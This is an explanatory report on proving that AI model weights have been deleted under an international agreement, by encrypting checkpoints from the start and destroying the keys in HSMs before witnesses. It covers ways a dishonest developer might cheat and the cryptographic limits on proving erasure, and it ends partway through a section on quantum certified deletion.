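# Crypto-shredding and witnessed key destruction as a way to verify deletion of AI model weights

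## AI model weights and the difficulty of proving deletion

Crypto-shredding makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its decryption key. It is an established way to dispose of data on disks and in rented cloud storage, and the US standards agency NIST calls it cryptographic erase. In principle, the same method could delete an AI model. If a developer has only ever stored the model in encrypted form, destroying one short key makes every stored copy useless at once, including copies that nobody can find, and outsiders can watch the destruction. This matters most when two parties distrust each other and one promises to delete a model but the other has no obvious way to check.

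Deleting an AI model's weights means deleting a file of numbers. A current AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation made mostly of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers that training has set in it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the number of weights as hundreds of billions to trillions. Anyone with the weights, the much shorter program that runs them and enough suitable chips can run the model and train it further.

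A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Rounding each weight to half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, often with the optimizer's state (the running figures that the training program needs to resume). In practice, then, a model is many files: checkpoints, the finished weights, compressed versions, backups, and a working copy on each group of machines that serves users.

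Copying any of these is quick. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit office line and under half an hour over a ten-gigabit line. The copy works exactly as well as the original. Unlike most things that arms inspectors have counted, such as plutonium, which leaves a smaller stock behind when someone takes some, the original file is unchanged by copying. The only record is a log, if one exists and is accurate.

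### Why a compute cap might call for deletion

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues' draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. If such a cap can be enforced, it is because large training runs are slow and need a lot of conspicuous hardware. The draft lets people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, by the draft's estimate, while a finished model can be copied in an afternoon.

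The cap applies to new training, but some existing models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 of them in mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 5 × 10^24. They would let these models stay in use and forbid only further training of more than 10^23 FLOP, because developers have published the weights of many such models and nobody can stop people from using a file they have already downloaded.

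That reason does not cover a model whose weights have never left its developer, and there is a case for deleting such a model. The proposals do not make this case themselves, but it can be inferred from them. Scher and colleagues concede that controls on training are no longer enough if someone has already trained a system that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, or one that could automate much of AI research. Governments would also have to police the system's use, which the researchers expect to be more invasive and harder to verify. Deleting the model would remove the need for that policing.

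Letting countries keep their existing models could also be unfair to the one that is behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones when an agreement begins. If the agreement set a cap below the leader's best model, the leader could keep a model that the other side was no longer allowed to build. The other side would probably not sign without asking for that model to be deleted, or at least made inaccessible.

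Stored weights also matter when a state leaves an agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on the fastest construction of a large data center so far, so that signatories can respond if an outsider starts building one. But a state that has kept a forbidden model does not need to train it again and needs only chips to run it. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a departing state to give up or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, but not to give up the weights. This would work as long as the state could not get more chips.

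Requiring deletion would make the draft treaty harder for signatories to accept, because the right to keep running existing models is part of what would make it tolerable. Deletion also doesn't stop a developer from training a similar model again. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train while staying under a 10^24 FLOP cap after about a year and a half, which is part of why they also want to restrict research on algorithms. Deletion is therefore worth demanding only alongside limits on training, and only for models dangerous or valuable enough to justify the trouble.

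*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a 2026 bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would create a federal agency to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence", according to the sponsors' summary. The bill is a domestic ban on capabilities, not a compute cap. It could still apply widely, because its definition includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit. The summary gives no method for the agency to establish that a system is gone.

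Research on verifying AI agreements offers little help with proving deletion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse, all aimed at unauthorized training and data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and making sure that a test examines the right model. Its most relevant suggestion is to use strong security to keep weights inside a data center and then monitor that center closely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with large-scale computing and mostly sets aside rules that a party could break with a small amount of it. Keeping a secret copy of the weights takes almost no computing. *Verification for International AI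 Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) includes appendices on a registry of models, model fingerprints and pairing an encrypted model with a particular device, all of which a deletion scheme could use. The draft treaty's fifteen articles contain no clause on deleting weights, although they provide for supervised destruction of chips, with a certificate for each disposal.

The emphasis on chips is reasonable, since chips are scarce, draw power, give off heat and come from a few factories. But because of it, a government wanting proof of deletion would have almost no earlier work to build on, and would first have to define what it wants proved.

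### Three claims about deletion

A developer who announces that it has deleted a model might mean any of three things:

1. This copy is gone.
2. Every copy the developer declared is gone.
3. No copy exists anywhere.

Inspection works well for a single copy. The inspector confirms what is on the drive and watches a machine overwrite it or grind it up. The main risk is that a developer could present an older or weaker model as the forbidden one, so the inspector needs an earlier record of the real file for comparison.

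To verify that declared copies have been deleted, inspectors need a list of them and must repeat the same work for each one. The list may be long, and the developer may not control every copy on it. Under the draft treaty, for example, a state must give checkpoints from monitored training runs to the treaty's technical body on request, so the inspectors themselves may hold copies that someone must later destroy. The work is tedious, but enough inspectors can do it, and it gives them good evidence about every drive on the list.

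Inspectors have almost no evidence about drives that a developer leaves off its list. Suppose a developer declares forty drives and keeps a forty-first in a bank vault. The inspectors check the forty, find everything in order and watch the shredding, but they would have seen the same things if the forty-first didn't exist. The claim that no copy exists anywhere is a negative claim, and Harack and colleagues count the lopsided burden of proof for such claims among the basic difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

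A wider search is more useful for ruling out forgotten copies than deliberately hidden ones. Let *s* be the chance that a search would find a surviving copy if there were one. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that a copy survives by 1 − *s*. Suppose a rival government initially puts the probability that a copy survives at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If the worry is a forgotten backup, a thorough search of the developer's systems might have *s* = 0.9, and finding nothing would lower the probability to about 2.4 percent. If the worry is a copy that the developer hid on purpose, *s* might be only 0.02, because the developer chose the place knowing where inspectors would look. The probability would then stay just under 20 percent.

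Inspectors may be unable to identify a copy of the weights even on a drive they examine. An encrypted copy looks like random data, as does every other encrypted backup in the building, and a dishonest developer would not hand over the key. Scher and colleagues face a similar problem with chips, and they distinguish clusters that a government has overlooked from clusters that it has concealed. For concealed chips, they can turn to factory output, sales records and electricity use. Those methods would not reveal a copy of the weights on an offline drive, because copying a file leaves no manufacturing or sales records and storing it offline uses no electricity.

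An employee could still report a hidden copy, and Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. But Wasil and colleagues note that a cheating state can weaken this method by involving few people. Hiding a drive takes only one or two people, while a secret training project needs many engineers, so the silence of other employees is weak evidence that no copy exists.

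### Encryption and the question of keys

The way around this is to arrange matters beforehand so that a hidden copy would be worthless. That takes a few standard tools.

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data, the plaintext, into unreadable ciphertext. For example, if the plaintext is 1011 and the key is 0110, flipping each plaintext bit where the key has a 1 gives the ciphertext 1101. Flipping the same bits again restores 1011. Someone who has 1101 but not the key cannot tell which of the sixteen possible four-bit messages it encodes.

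The toy cipher needs a key as long as the message. Practical ciphers can encrypt any amount of data with a short key, and their security depends on how long they would take to break. A common key size is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Someone could write the key for a two-terabyte model on a sticky note as 64 characters, yet an attacker guessing it would face about 10^77 possibilities. A key this short is easy to destroy, but it is also even easier to copy than the weights.

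Hardware security modules (HSMs) exist for that reason. An HSM is a tamper-resistant device that creates, holds and uses keys without revealing them. Typically, a data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which is meant never to leave the HSM, encrypts the data key. To load the model, a server sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which decrypts it internally and returns the data key. Erasing the keys inside an HSM is called zeroization.

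Devices fail, and no developer would let access to an expensive model depend on a single one. Threshold sharing allows a backup that no one person can use. It splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. For example, if the secret is 7, three people could each hold one point on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can work out the line and find the 7 at *x* = 0, but lines through a single point can give any secret. Real schemes use remainder arithmetic on very large numbers so that this holds exactly. For witnesses to conclude that the secret is unrecoverable, they must see *n* − *k* + 1 shares destroyed, which is two of the three here, and have grounds to believe that nobody copied those shares first.

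The remaining tool is the hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A developer can publish the hash of its weights without revealing the weights, and an inspector can later use it to confirm that a file is exactly the same. Hashes don't help inspectors find hidden copies, because changing one weight out of a trillion produces a different hash but leaves a model that behaves almost identically.

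Together, these parts suggest another way to prove deletion. The developer encrypts the weights from the first checkpoint onward, using keys that HSMs create and hold, and outside witnesses record how many keys and backup shares exist. When the model is to be deleted, the witnesses watch those keys being destroyed, which makes every encrypted copy useless wherever it is stored. Verifiers then need to establish where all the keys are and whether a plaintext copy ever existed, rather than track down every copy of the weights. Each part is in ordinary use, but no published scheme appears to combine them for model weights, so the combination is an inference from established practice.

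Proving that every key was destroyed is easier than proving that every copy of the weights was deleted, because keys can be few, created in front of witnesses, and kept only in devices that can be counted. It is still hard to prove that no plaintext copy remains, because a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and a plaintext copy taken at any point in its history would survive the destruction of every key. But that claim now concerns a limited set of machines over a known period, rather than every drive in the world, and a developer can open those machines to scrutiny if it prepares early enough.

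## Keeping weights encrypted from the first checkpoint to key destruction

The closest published proposal to this design is model locking. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes AI chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that nobody can run the model outside approved hardware without a key. A national regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators would issue the keys, possibly only if several parties agree. Model locking is meant to control when a model is released. The laboratory that trained the model can keep using it internally, and nobody destroys a key.

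Turning encryption into a means of deletion takes six steps:

1. Witnesses watch HSMs generate a wrapping key from randomness that several parties supply.
2. The training system encrypts each checkpoint under a data key before writing it to storage, and stores the data key only in wrapped form.
3. The HSMs release data keys only to machines that have shown what software they run, and log each release.
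4. Witnesses keep an inventory of every backup HSM and every key share.
5. Before the destruction, witnesses watch the developer decrypt the ciphertext and test the model inside.
6. The developer destroys every wrapping key, backup and share in front of the witnesses, and shows that decryption now fails.

### Two layers of keys

Write *W* for the weights, *DK* for the data key and *WK* for the wrapping key. The developer stores two things:

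*C* = Enc(*DK*, *W*)

*D* = Wrap(*WK*, *DK*)

Recovering *W* from *C* requires *DK*, which can only be recovered from *D* with *WK*. Without *WK*, neither stored object can be decrypted. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents the same arrangement for its storage customers and calls it envelope encryption. It suits large files because the HSM handles only short keys, while ordinary servers encrypt the files themselves.

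| Object | May it survive the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext *C* | Yes, in any number of copies |
| Wrapped data key *D* | Yes |
| Hashes of the weights, release logs | Yes, as evidence |
| Wrapping key *WK* | No, in no device or backup |
| Shares of *WK* | At most *k* − 1 of them |
| Data key *DK* in plaintext | No |
| Weights *W* in plaintext | No |

This only works if *D* is the only wrapped form of *DK*. Suppose an engineer also wraps *DK* under a second key, *WK′*, so that a data center on another continent can load the model. The weights can then still be decrypted after *WK* is destroyed, because *WK′* also unwraps *DK*. Scher and Thiergart suggest encrypting weights with the public keys of the particular chips that will run them, which would help inspectors know where a model is in use. This would make deletion harder to verify, because someone would have to destroy the private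 key in every one of those chips, and a handful of HSMs is easier to account for. Scher and Thiergart also expect the method to fail against physical attacks on the chips unless manufacturers harden them considerably.

The developer also has to decide which files share a wrapping key. Destroying *WK* deletes everything under it, so a model the developer may keep needs a different wrapping key from one it may have to delete.

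### A trillion-parameter example

The two-terabyte model described earlier has a trillion parameters (another name for weights), but a checkpoint from which its training can resume is much bigger. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for this model: two bytes for the working weight, and twelve for a more precise copy of it plus two running averages that the optimizer keeps. This is close to the 13.8 TB checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports tests on an internal model with two trillion parameters, for which these storage figures would double.

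Developers save checkpoints frequently because large training runs are often interrupted. Han and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. *BitSnap* (2025) gives a few hundred training steps as the typical interval between saves. A developer that saved every hour for 90 days and kept everything would have 2,160 checkpoints totaling 30,240 TB, enough to fill 1,260 drives of 24 TB each. In practice a developer would erase many of these checkpoints, but inspectors would have no good way to confirm that it had.

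A single 32-byte wrapping key can cover all 2,160 checkpoints. If each checkpoint has its own data key, the wrapped data keys add about 86 kilobytes, which the developer doesn't need to destroy. The amount of data to destroy therefore falls by a factor of about 10^15.

Unfortunately, the secret that must not leak has shrunk by the same factor. A hidden channel that carries one bit per second out of a data center, such as a status light programmed to flicker, would leak a 256-bit key in 4 minutes and 16 seconds. It would take about 500,000 years to leak the 2 TB of weights. Limiting outgoing traffic, which protects the weights from theft quite well, therefore hardly protects the keys.

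Data keys are as dangerous as the wrapping key in this respect. Anyone with a data key and the matching ciphertext can recover that checkpoint, even after *WK* is destroyed. Giving each checkpoint its own data key only partly limits the damage, because a checkpoint from an hour before the end of training is nearly as good as the finished model. Data keys are also more exposed, since they have to leave the HSM whenever a machine saves or loads the model, while *WK* can stay inside.

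### Generating the wrapping key

An HSM attaches attributes to each key it creates. Under PKCS #11, the usual programming interface for these devices, one attribute marks a key as non-extractable, so that no ordinary command will export it, even in encrypted form. Another records whether the key has been non-extractable since its creation. The second attribute matters to a witness because an owner could export a key first and mark it non-extractable afterward.

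A witness can check these attributes through key attestation, which many HSMs support. The HSM signs a statement about the key, using a device key that the manufacturer certified at the factory. The signature shows that a genuine device of that make held a key with those attributes when it signed. It doesn't protect against a manufacturer that certifies a rigged device, and it doesn't rule out copying through the manufacturer's own backup functions.

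Buyers usually judge an HSM's physical strength by its level under FIPS 140-3, the standard that the US and Canadian governments require for cryptographic equipment. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade hardware. At Level 2, tampering must leave visible signs, for example on seals or an opaque coating. At Level 3, the device must erase its keys when someone opens a cover, and operators must identify themselves individually. Level 4 requires a tamper-detecting envelope around the whole device and protection against abnormal voltages, abnormal temperatures and deliberately induced faults.

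Level 3 is the minimum that would make sense here, and Level 4 would be better. A bank buys an HSM to protect its own keys from thieves, but in a deletion scheme the device has to keep a key from its owner, who may have it in a locked building for years and may be able to get help from a national intelligence agency. A certificate shows only that a laboratory tested the design, so witnesses would still want to choose the devices at random from a larger batch and take some of the others apart.

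A manufacturer that has rigged the device's random number generator could also work out *WK* later without touching the HSM. The usual remedy is to have several parties contribute to the key. Payment HSMs have long built keys this way. Different bank officers each type in a component, and the device combines the components by flipping bits, as in the toy cipher above, so no officer alone knows the result.

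That procedure needs three changes for deletion. Bank officers often keep their components on paper in separate safes so that the bank can rebuild the key after a failure. Here those papers would be a backup of *WK*, so each party must destroy its component. For the same reason, the HSM should mix in a random value of its own that never leaves the device. Each party must also keep its component secret from the others, which it can do by encrypting the component to the HSM's public key.

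The third change concerns whoever goes last. With simple bit-flipping, a device that has already seen components combining to 1101 and wants the key to be 1111 only has to supply 0010. A hash prevents this:

*WK* = SHA-256(*r*₀ ‖ *r*₁ ‖ … ‖ *r*ₙ)

Here *r*₀ comes from the device, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ come from the parties, and ‖ joins values end to end. Nobody knows how to choose one input to make the hash equal a particular value. Regenerating *WK* requires every input, so any one party can prevent it by picking its value at random, telling nobody and destroying it. A rival government can do this itself, so it doesn't have to trust the other parties.

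A rigged HSM could still accept these contributions and ignore them. A general cryptographic technique called cut-and-choose could detect this. The device would prepare 100 candidate keys, each from fresh contributions, and publish a test encryption under each. The witnesses would pick 99 at random, have the device reveal the inputs for those keys, and check that they reproduce the published encryptions. They would keep the remaining candidate as *WK*. A device that ignored the contributions for only one candidate would have a 1 percent chance of going undetected. Non-exportable keys, key attestation and component entry are standard features, but this check would need special firmware, and applying it to keys for model weights is an inference.

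### Encrypting checkpoints before they reach storage

When a checkpoint save begins, the HSM generates a data key and returns it in plaintext (*DK*) and in encrypted form (*D*). The training machines encrypt the checkpoint with *DK*, erase *DK*, and store *D* next to the ciphertext. Cloud key services already offer a single command that returns a new data key in both forms.

Encryption should be able to keep up with checkpoint writes. The Megatron-LM system wrote its checkpoints at no more than 273 gigabytes per second across 384 machines, or about 0.7 gigabytes per second each, which is slower than one modern processor core can encrypt. Each GPU writes its own piece of the checkpoint, so the machines can encrypt the pieces in parallel.

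Ensuring that every save is encrypted is harder. Han and colleagues' system keeps checkpoint data in a machine's own memory, in a neighboring machine's memory and in remote storage. The first two lose their contents when the power goes off. But most of the frequent saves are differential, recording only what has changed since the last full checkpoint. Someone with an old full checkpoint and the later differences can rebuild the latest weights, so the system must encrypt the differences as well. Versions that engineers compress for faster use or train further for a particular customer also need encryption, since any unencrypted export would survive the deletion.

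Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, propose hardware that would make such a bypass much harder. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a small secure processor between the chip and the outside. That processor could encrypt all weights leaving the enclosure, and opening the enclosure would wipe the secrets inside and permanently disable the chip. Changing the processor's software would require signatures from *k* of *n* authorized parties. They were confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expected development to take several years and did not yet know how secure it would be. Until such chips exist, a developer would have to encrypt in software and let outsiders inspect that software. The tools for this are all on the market, but no available product combines complete coverage with outside inspection.

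### Releasing data keys to attested machines

A machine needs *DK* to load the model, but its operator should not be able to read the key. The commercial solution is confidential computing, which runs software in a hardware-protected area. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on current AI chips. The processor encrypts the protected area's memory with keys that the surrounding operating system never has. At launch, the hardware measures the software and signs the measurement, producing an attestation whose signature can be traced to the manufacturer. The GPU also produces an attestation, and it releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain passes verification.

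An HSM can require the same evidence before it releases a data key. It compares the signed measurement with a list of approved programs and, if it finds a match, sends *DK* encrypted so that only the protected area can read it. The approved program would load the model and answer queries but have no function for exporting weights. *Amulet* (2025) follows this pattern on users' own devices, which download an encrypted model and receive its key only after attestation. Microsoft and Amazon sell this kind of key release for ordinary cloud data.

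The protection has known gaps. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that the weights sit unencrypted in the GPU's memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that designers built these systems mainly to withstand software attacks. An owner could also physically tamper with the hardware.

Each time a data key is released, a log should record the time, the checkpoint, the machine and the measured program. At deletion, witnesses can use this log to identify every machine that ever received a data key. The log would be weak evidence if only the developer maintained it, since the developer could release a key without recording it.

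*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) analyzes a stronger arrangement called transparent decryption, in which several trustees hold shares of the decryption key. Anyone who wants something decrypted must first enter the request in a log. The trustees use their shares only after checking a proof that the log contains the request and that nothing has been removed or altered since their last check. Each trustee stores a short hash of the log's last known state so that it can detect such changes.

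For model weights, the developer, its government and a rival government could each run a trustee. If all three were required, no machine could load the model without leaving a trace that the rival could see. The developer would probably object, and may well refuse, because the rival could shut down its business by switching off one trustee. A threshold of two out of three would let the developer and its government carry on without the rival, but those two could also agree to skip the log, so the rival would have a weaker guarantee.

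### Counting backups and shares

Non-extractable keys can still have copies, because HSM makers provide ways to back them up. Thales's Luna devices can clone keys to any other device in the same cloning domain, a group of devices that share a secret. Entrust's nShield devices store keys as encrypted files on an ordinary computer, where any HSM in the same "security world" can load them. In that case, erasing *WK* from one device accomplishes little while the encrypted file and a working device remain. Deletion instead depends on destroying the security world's master key, which is one level above *WK*.

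An inventory therefore has to cover every device that could load *WK*, including spares that have never done so. Suppose a developer runs two HSMs at its main site and two at a second site, keeps one backup device in a vault, and has split a recovery copy of *WK* into five shares, any three of which can reconstruct it. The witnesses must see all five devices erased and at least 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 shares destroyed. Destroying all five shares would be simpler and leave less to argue about.

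The inventory has to begin at the ceremony that creates the key, because a witness who arrives a year later and finds five devices cannot tell whether there was once a sixth. If the witnesses hold part of the cloning secret, the owner shouldn't be able to enroll another device without them. They can also seal the devices, film the room and have each HSM's signed records sent to them regularly. HSM owners already do most of this to protect themselves, but they don't currently give an adversary a veto over new backups.

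### Testing the model before destroying the key

As with the inspection of a single drive, a developer could present a weaker model in place of the forbidden one. The witnesses therefore need to verify, before the key is destroyed, that the ciphertext contains the forbidden model.

The witnesses can watch *C* being decrypted and compare the hash of the result with a hash of *W* that the developer registered while the model was in use. A match doesn't show that the registered file was the real model, so the witnesses also need evidence linking the hash to the service that customers or researchers were using.

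*Attestable Audit* (2026) describes one such tie. An open-source server runs in a protected area, computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the signed attestation. A separate audit links the same hash to benchmark scores without revealing the weights to anyone. If a developer ran its public service this way, outsiders would collect evidence over time of which weights it was using to answer queries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the work by Scher and Thiergart suggests similarly comparing the weights under evaluation with those used in training or deployment, to catch a weaker substitute. It warns that current AI chips may not be secure enough for this against a well-resourced state.

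*If you can't trust then verify* relies less on the chips. A data center's operator gives the verifier a hash of each output as the model produces it. Later the verifier picks outputs to audit, and the operator brings the input and the weights into a sealed audit room, where computers belonging to both sides repeat the calculation. At a deletion ceremony, the witnesses could decrypt *C* in such a room and re-run outputs from months earlier. Even if a substitute model had a one-in-ten chance of reproducing any given output, its chance of reproducing twenty in a row would be only 10^−20. The developer would have to ensure that identical inputs give identical results, which takes some care because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order and round differently.

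Testing every checkpoint would take too long, but testing a random sample can be enough to detect decoys. If a tenth of the 2,160 checkpoints were decoys, a sample of 30 would include at least one about 96 percent of the time.

The test is risky because it puts a complete plaintext copy of the model in a room with people who have reason to want it. The machines should have no permanent storage and no outside connection, and both sides should watch someone cut the power at the end. Attested servers and audit software exist, at least as research systems, but the idea that they could be used to establish what a ceremony is about to delete is another inference.

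### Why the cipher must commit to its key

With AES-GCM, the most common way of encrypting stored data, someone who chooses the keys can make a ciphertext that decrypts without error under more than one key. A dishonest developer could do this, because it would both choose the keys and encrypt the weights.

AES-GCM adds a short tag to each ciphertext so that the recipient can check that nobody has altered it. The tag comes from a simple polynomial in the ciphertext, with coefficients that depend on the key. Here is a toy version with a ciphertext of two numbers, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 17:

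tag = *c*₁*H*² + *c*₂*H* + *m*

Suppose one key gives *H* = 2 and *m* = 5, and another gives *H* = 3 and *m* = 1. For the ciphertext (3, 6), the first key gives 12 + 12 + 5 = 29 and the second gives 27 + 18 + 1 = 46. Both sums leave 12 when divided by 17, so both keys accept the ciphertext, but each decrypts it to something different. To find this ciphertext, one chooses *c*₁ = 3 and solves a linear equation for *c*₂. Real AES-GCM uses much larger numbers, but someone who knows both keys still has only one linear equation to solve.

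In *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment*, Albertini, Duong and colleagues (2022) built a tool that creates a single ciphertext that opens as two different valid files under two different keys. It works with formats that include PDFs, Windows programs and medical images. The tool puts each file's contents where the other file's format allows meaningless data.

A developer could try the same with weights. It would make a ciphertext that decrypts to the model under *DK*, which the witnesses see, and hide a second copy in a different region under a secret key. The witnesses would test the model, destroy *WK* and certify that the archived ciphertext can no longer be decrypted, while the developer could still decrypt the second copy. The file would need room for that copy, so a 4 TB file for a 2 TB model should raise suspicion. A 14 TB checkpoint could hide it easily,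 unless the witnesses also check that the optimizer's state is genuine.

A key-committing cipher rules this out. *RFC 9771* (Bozhko, 2025), from the Internet Research Task Force, defines key commitment as the guarantee that it is hard to find two different keys that produce the same ciphertext. It lists envelope encryption as one application. *Blockcipher-Based Key Commitment for Nonce-Derived Schemes* (Kampanakis, Halevi and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk in systems with wrapped keys, where an attacker can wrap different data keys for different users so that the same ciphertext decrypts differently for each.

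Real products have had this weakness. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) disclosed that six AWS encryption libraries let an attacker replace a wrapped data key with another if the user kept the key in a separate file. AWS fixed the flaw by binding the wrapped key to the ciphertext. A few months later, AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* (2026) reported a way around the commitment check in another AWS library, which again allowed one ciphertext to decrypt to several plaintexts. Witnesses should therefore bring their own decryption software, because a commitment works only if the program reading the file checks it.

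Adding key commitment requires little overhead. Kampanakis and colleagues add a 32-byte value that depends on the key, which takes three extra AES operations per message. Bellare and Hoang modify AES-GCM to commit to its key without making the ciphertext any longer. But developers have to opt in to the feature. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), issued for its revision of the GCM standard, contains no question about key commitment.

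AES-GCM can also encrypt at most about 2^36 bytes, or 69 GB, per message, so a 2 TB file needs at least 30 separate encryptions. Each must commit to its key, and the developer should register a signed list of all the pieces so that nobody can later swap one.

Key commitment solves a fairly narrow problem. It lets the witnesses ignore the ciphertexts they have registered and tested, wherever copies end up. A developer that wants to cheat can still encrypt a second copy of the weights under a secret key and hide it as a separate file.

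### Destroying the keys

The destruction should follow the content test immediately, so that nobody can swap a device or a file in between. The developer first shuts down every machine that, according to the release log, still holds a data key or the weights. It then zeroizes each HSM on the inventory and destroys the key shares. Zeroization is a standard function of any certified HSM and takes seconds. The witnesses may also want to see the devices shredded, in case the erase command is faulty or rigged. The organizations that run the DNSSEC root, whose keys authenticate internet domain names, already handle their keys this way, following a script in front of witnesses.

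Finally, the witnesses check that the developer can no longer decrypt the weights. They choose several wrapped data keys, including the one from the content test, and submit them to each HSM before anyone shreds it. Every attempt to unwrap a key should fail. The witnesses should also have the developer run its ordinary disaster recovery procedure with its usual backups. If this restores the model, the inventory was incomplete. The recovery test is good at finding a forgotten backup but poor at finding a hidden clone of the HSM, because a developer that has a clone won't use it during the test.

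## What cryptographic theory and erasure standards say key destruction proves

The idea of deleting data by destroying its key dates to *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996), which dealt with files that remain on backup tapes after a user deletes them from a computer. The tapes may be stored off-site, and removing one file would mean fetching and rewriting them all. The proposed system encrypted each file with its own key before writing it to tape, so erasing one entry in a table of keys made every backup copy of that file unreadable. The system also backed up the table to tape, encrypted under a master key that it replaced regularly so that old copies of the table could no longer be read.

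*The Ephemerizer* (Perlman, 2005) proposes having a separate service manage the keys. The service publishes public keys with expiry dates and destroys each matching private key when its date arrives. To make a message unreadable after a certain date, a user encrypts it under the key that expires then, and adds another layer of encryption so that the service can't read it. Users who worry that one service might fail early can use several.

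Both designs assume that the data's owner wants it deleted and that the adversary is someone who later obtains a tape or a court order. When a treaty requires a model's deletion, the owner is the party under suspicion, and results in cryptographic theory are rather discouraging for that case.

### Why no test can show that a key is gone

Suppose a developer can read a key *K*, and an inspector devises a test to establish that the developer has erased it. The test can be as elaborate as the inspector likes, with thousands of questions and answers. An honest developer erases *K* and follows the instructions. A dishonest one copies *K* onto a memory card, puts the card in a drawer, and then does exactly what the honest one does. The inspector receives the same messages from both or, if the test involves chance, messages with the same probabilities:

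P(messages | *K* erased) = P(messages | *K* copied, then erased)

Because the test result is equally likely whether or not a hidden copy exists, a rival government that saw a 20 percent chance of a hidden copy before the test should see the same chance afterward. In the earlier formula for searches, *s* would be zero, so even a poor physical search does slightly better. More computing power wouldn't help the inspector, because the dishonest developer isn't relying on any problem being hard to solve.

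A developer can easily prove that it has a key by decrypting something the inspector has encrypted. But a failure to decrypt is weak evidence that the key is gone, because a developer that still has the key can fail on purpose. The recovery test at the end of the ceremony has the same weakness.

The argument assumes that the developer could read the key and hide a copy from the inspector. The design tries to make the first assumption false, because the developer never sees the wrapping key if the HSMs work as intended. The evidence for this comes from the hardware, the creation ceremony and the years of custody, with very little from the day of destruction. A developer that exported the key even once, five years earlier, is in the same position as the one with the memory card. The argument applies in full to any data key that an engineer could ever read.

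### Proofs of erasure and certified deletion

Two results seem to get around this, and each does so by dropping one of the assumptions.

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to clear possible malware from small devices such as sensors. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its memory can hold, which leaves no room for a hidden copy of the old contents. The device must then return a checksum of all the random data. The secret that the checksum depends on arrives last, so the device can't compute the checksum piece by piece and discard the data as it goes.

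If the device has 1,000 bytes of writable memory and malware keeps a 32-byte key there, only 968 bytes are left for the random data. Random data doesn't compress, so the device would have to guess the missing 256 bits to answer correctly. A correct answer is therefore very good evidence that the old contents are gone, provided the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and the device can't get help from another computer during the test.

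A key fits almost anywhere, so an HSM is a weaker candidate for the test than its small size and ease of isolation might suggest. Storage devices often have more space than their users can reach. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which 900 GB is accessible. The other 124 GB could hold nearly four billion 256-bit keys. The test also cannot detect a copy that left the device before it began.

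The method would work better on the machines that ran the model. A server with 1.5 TB of memory could receive that much random data in about two minutes over a 100-gigabit connection. If the witnesses underestimated its memory by 10 percent, the uncounted 150 GB still could not hold even the 500 GB compressed version of the trillion-parameter model. Someone would have to unplug every other connection first and test the server's drives as well. This use is an inference from Perito and Tsudik's work. It would clear plaintext weights from known machines but would not establish anything about the keys.

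*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2020) describes a scheme that uses quantum states to prevent copying. Ordinary bits can be read and duplicated without leaving a trace, but nobody can duplicate an unknown quantum state, and reading one generally disturbs it. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can store a 0 or 1 in either of two ways. Measuring it in the way it was stored returns the bit, while measuring it in the other way returns a random result and destroys the bit.

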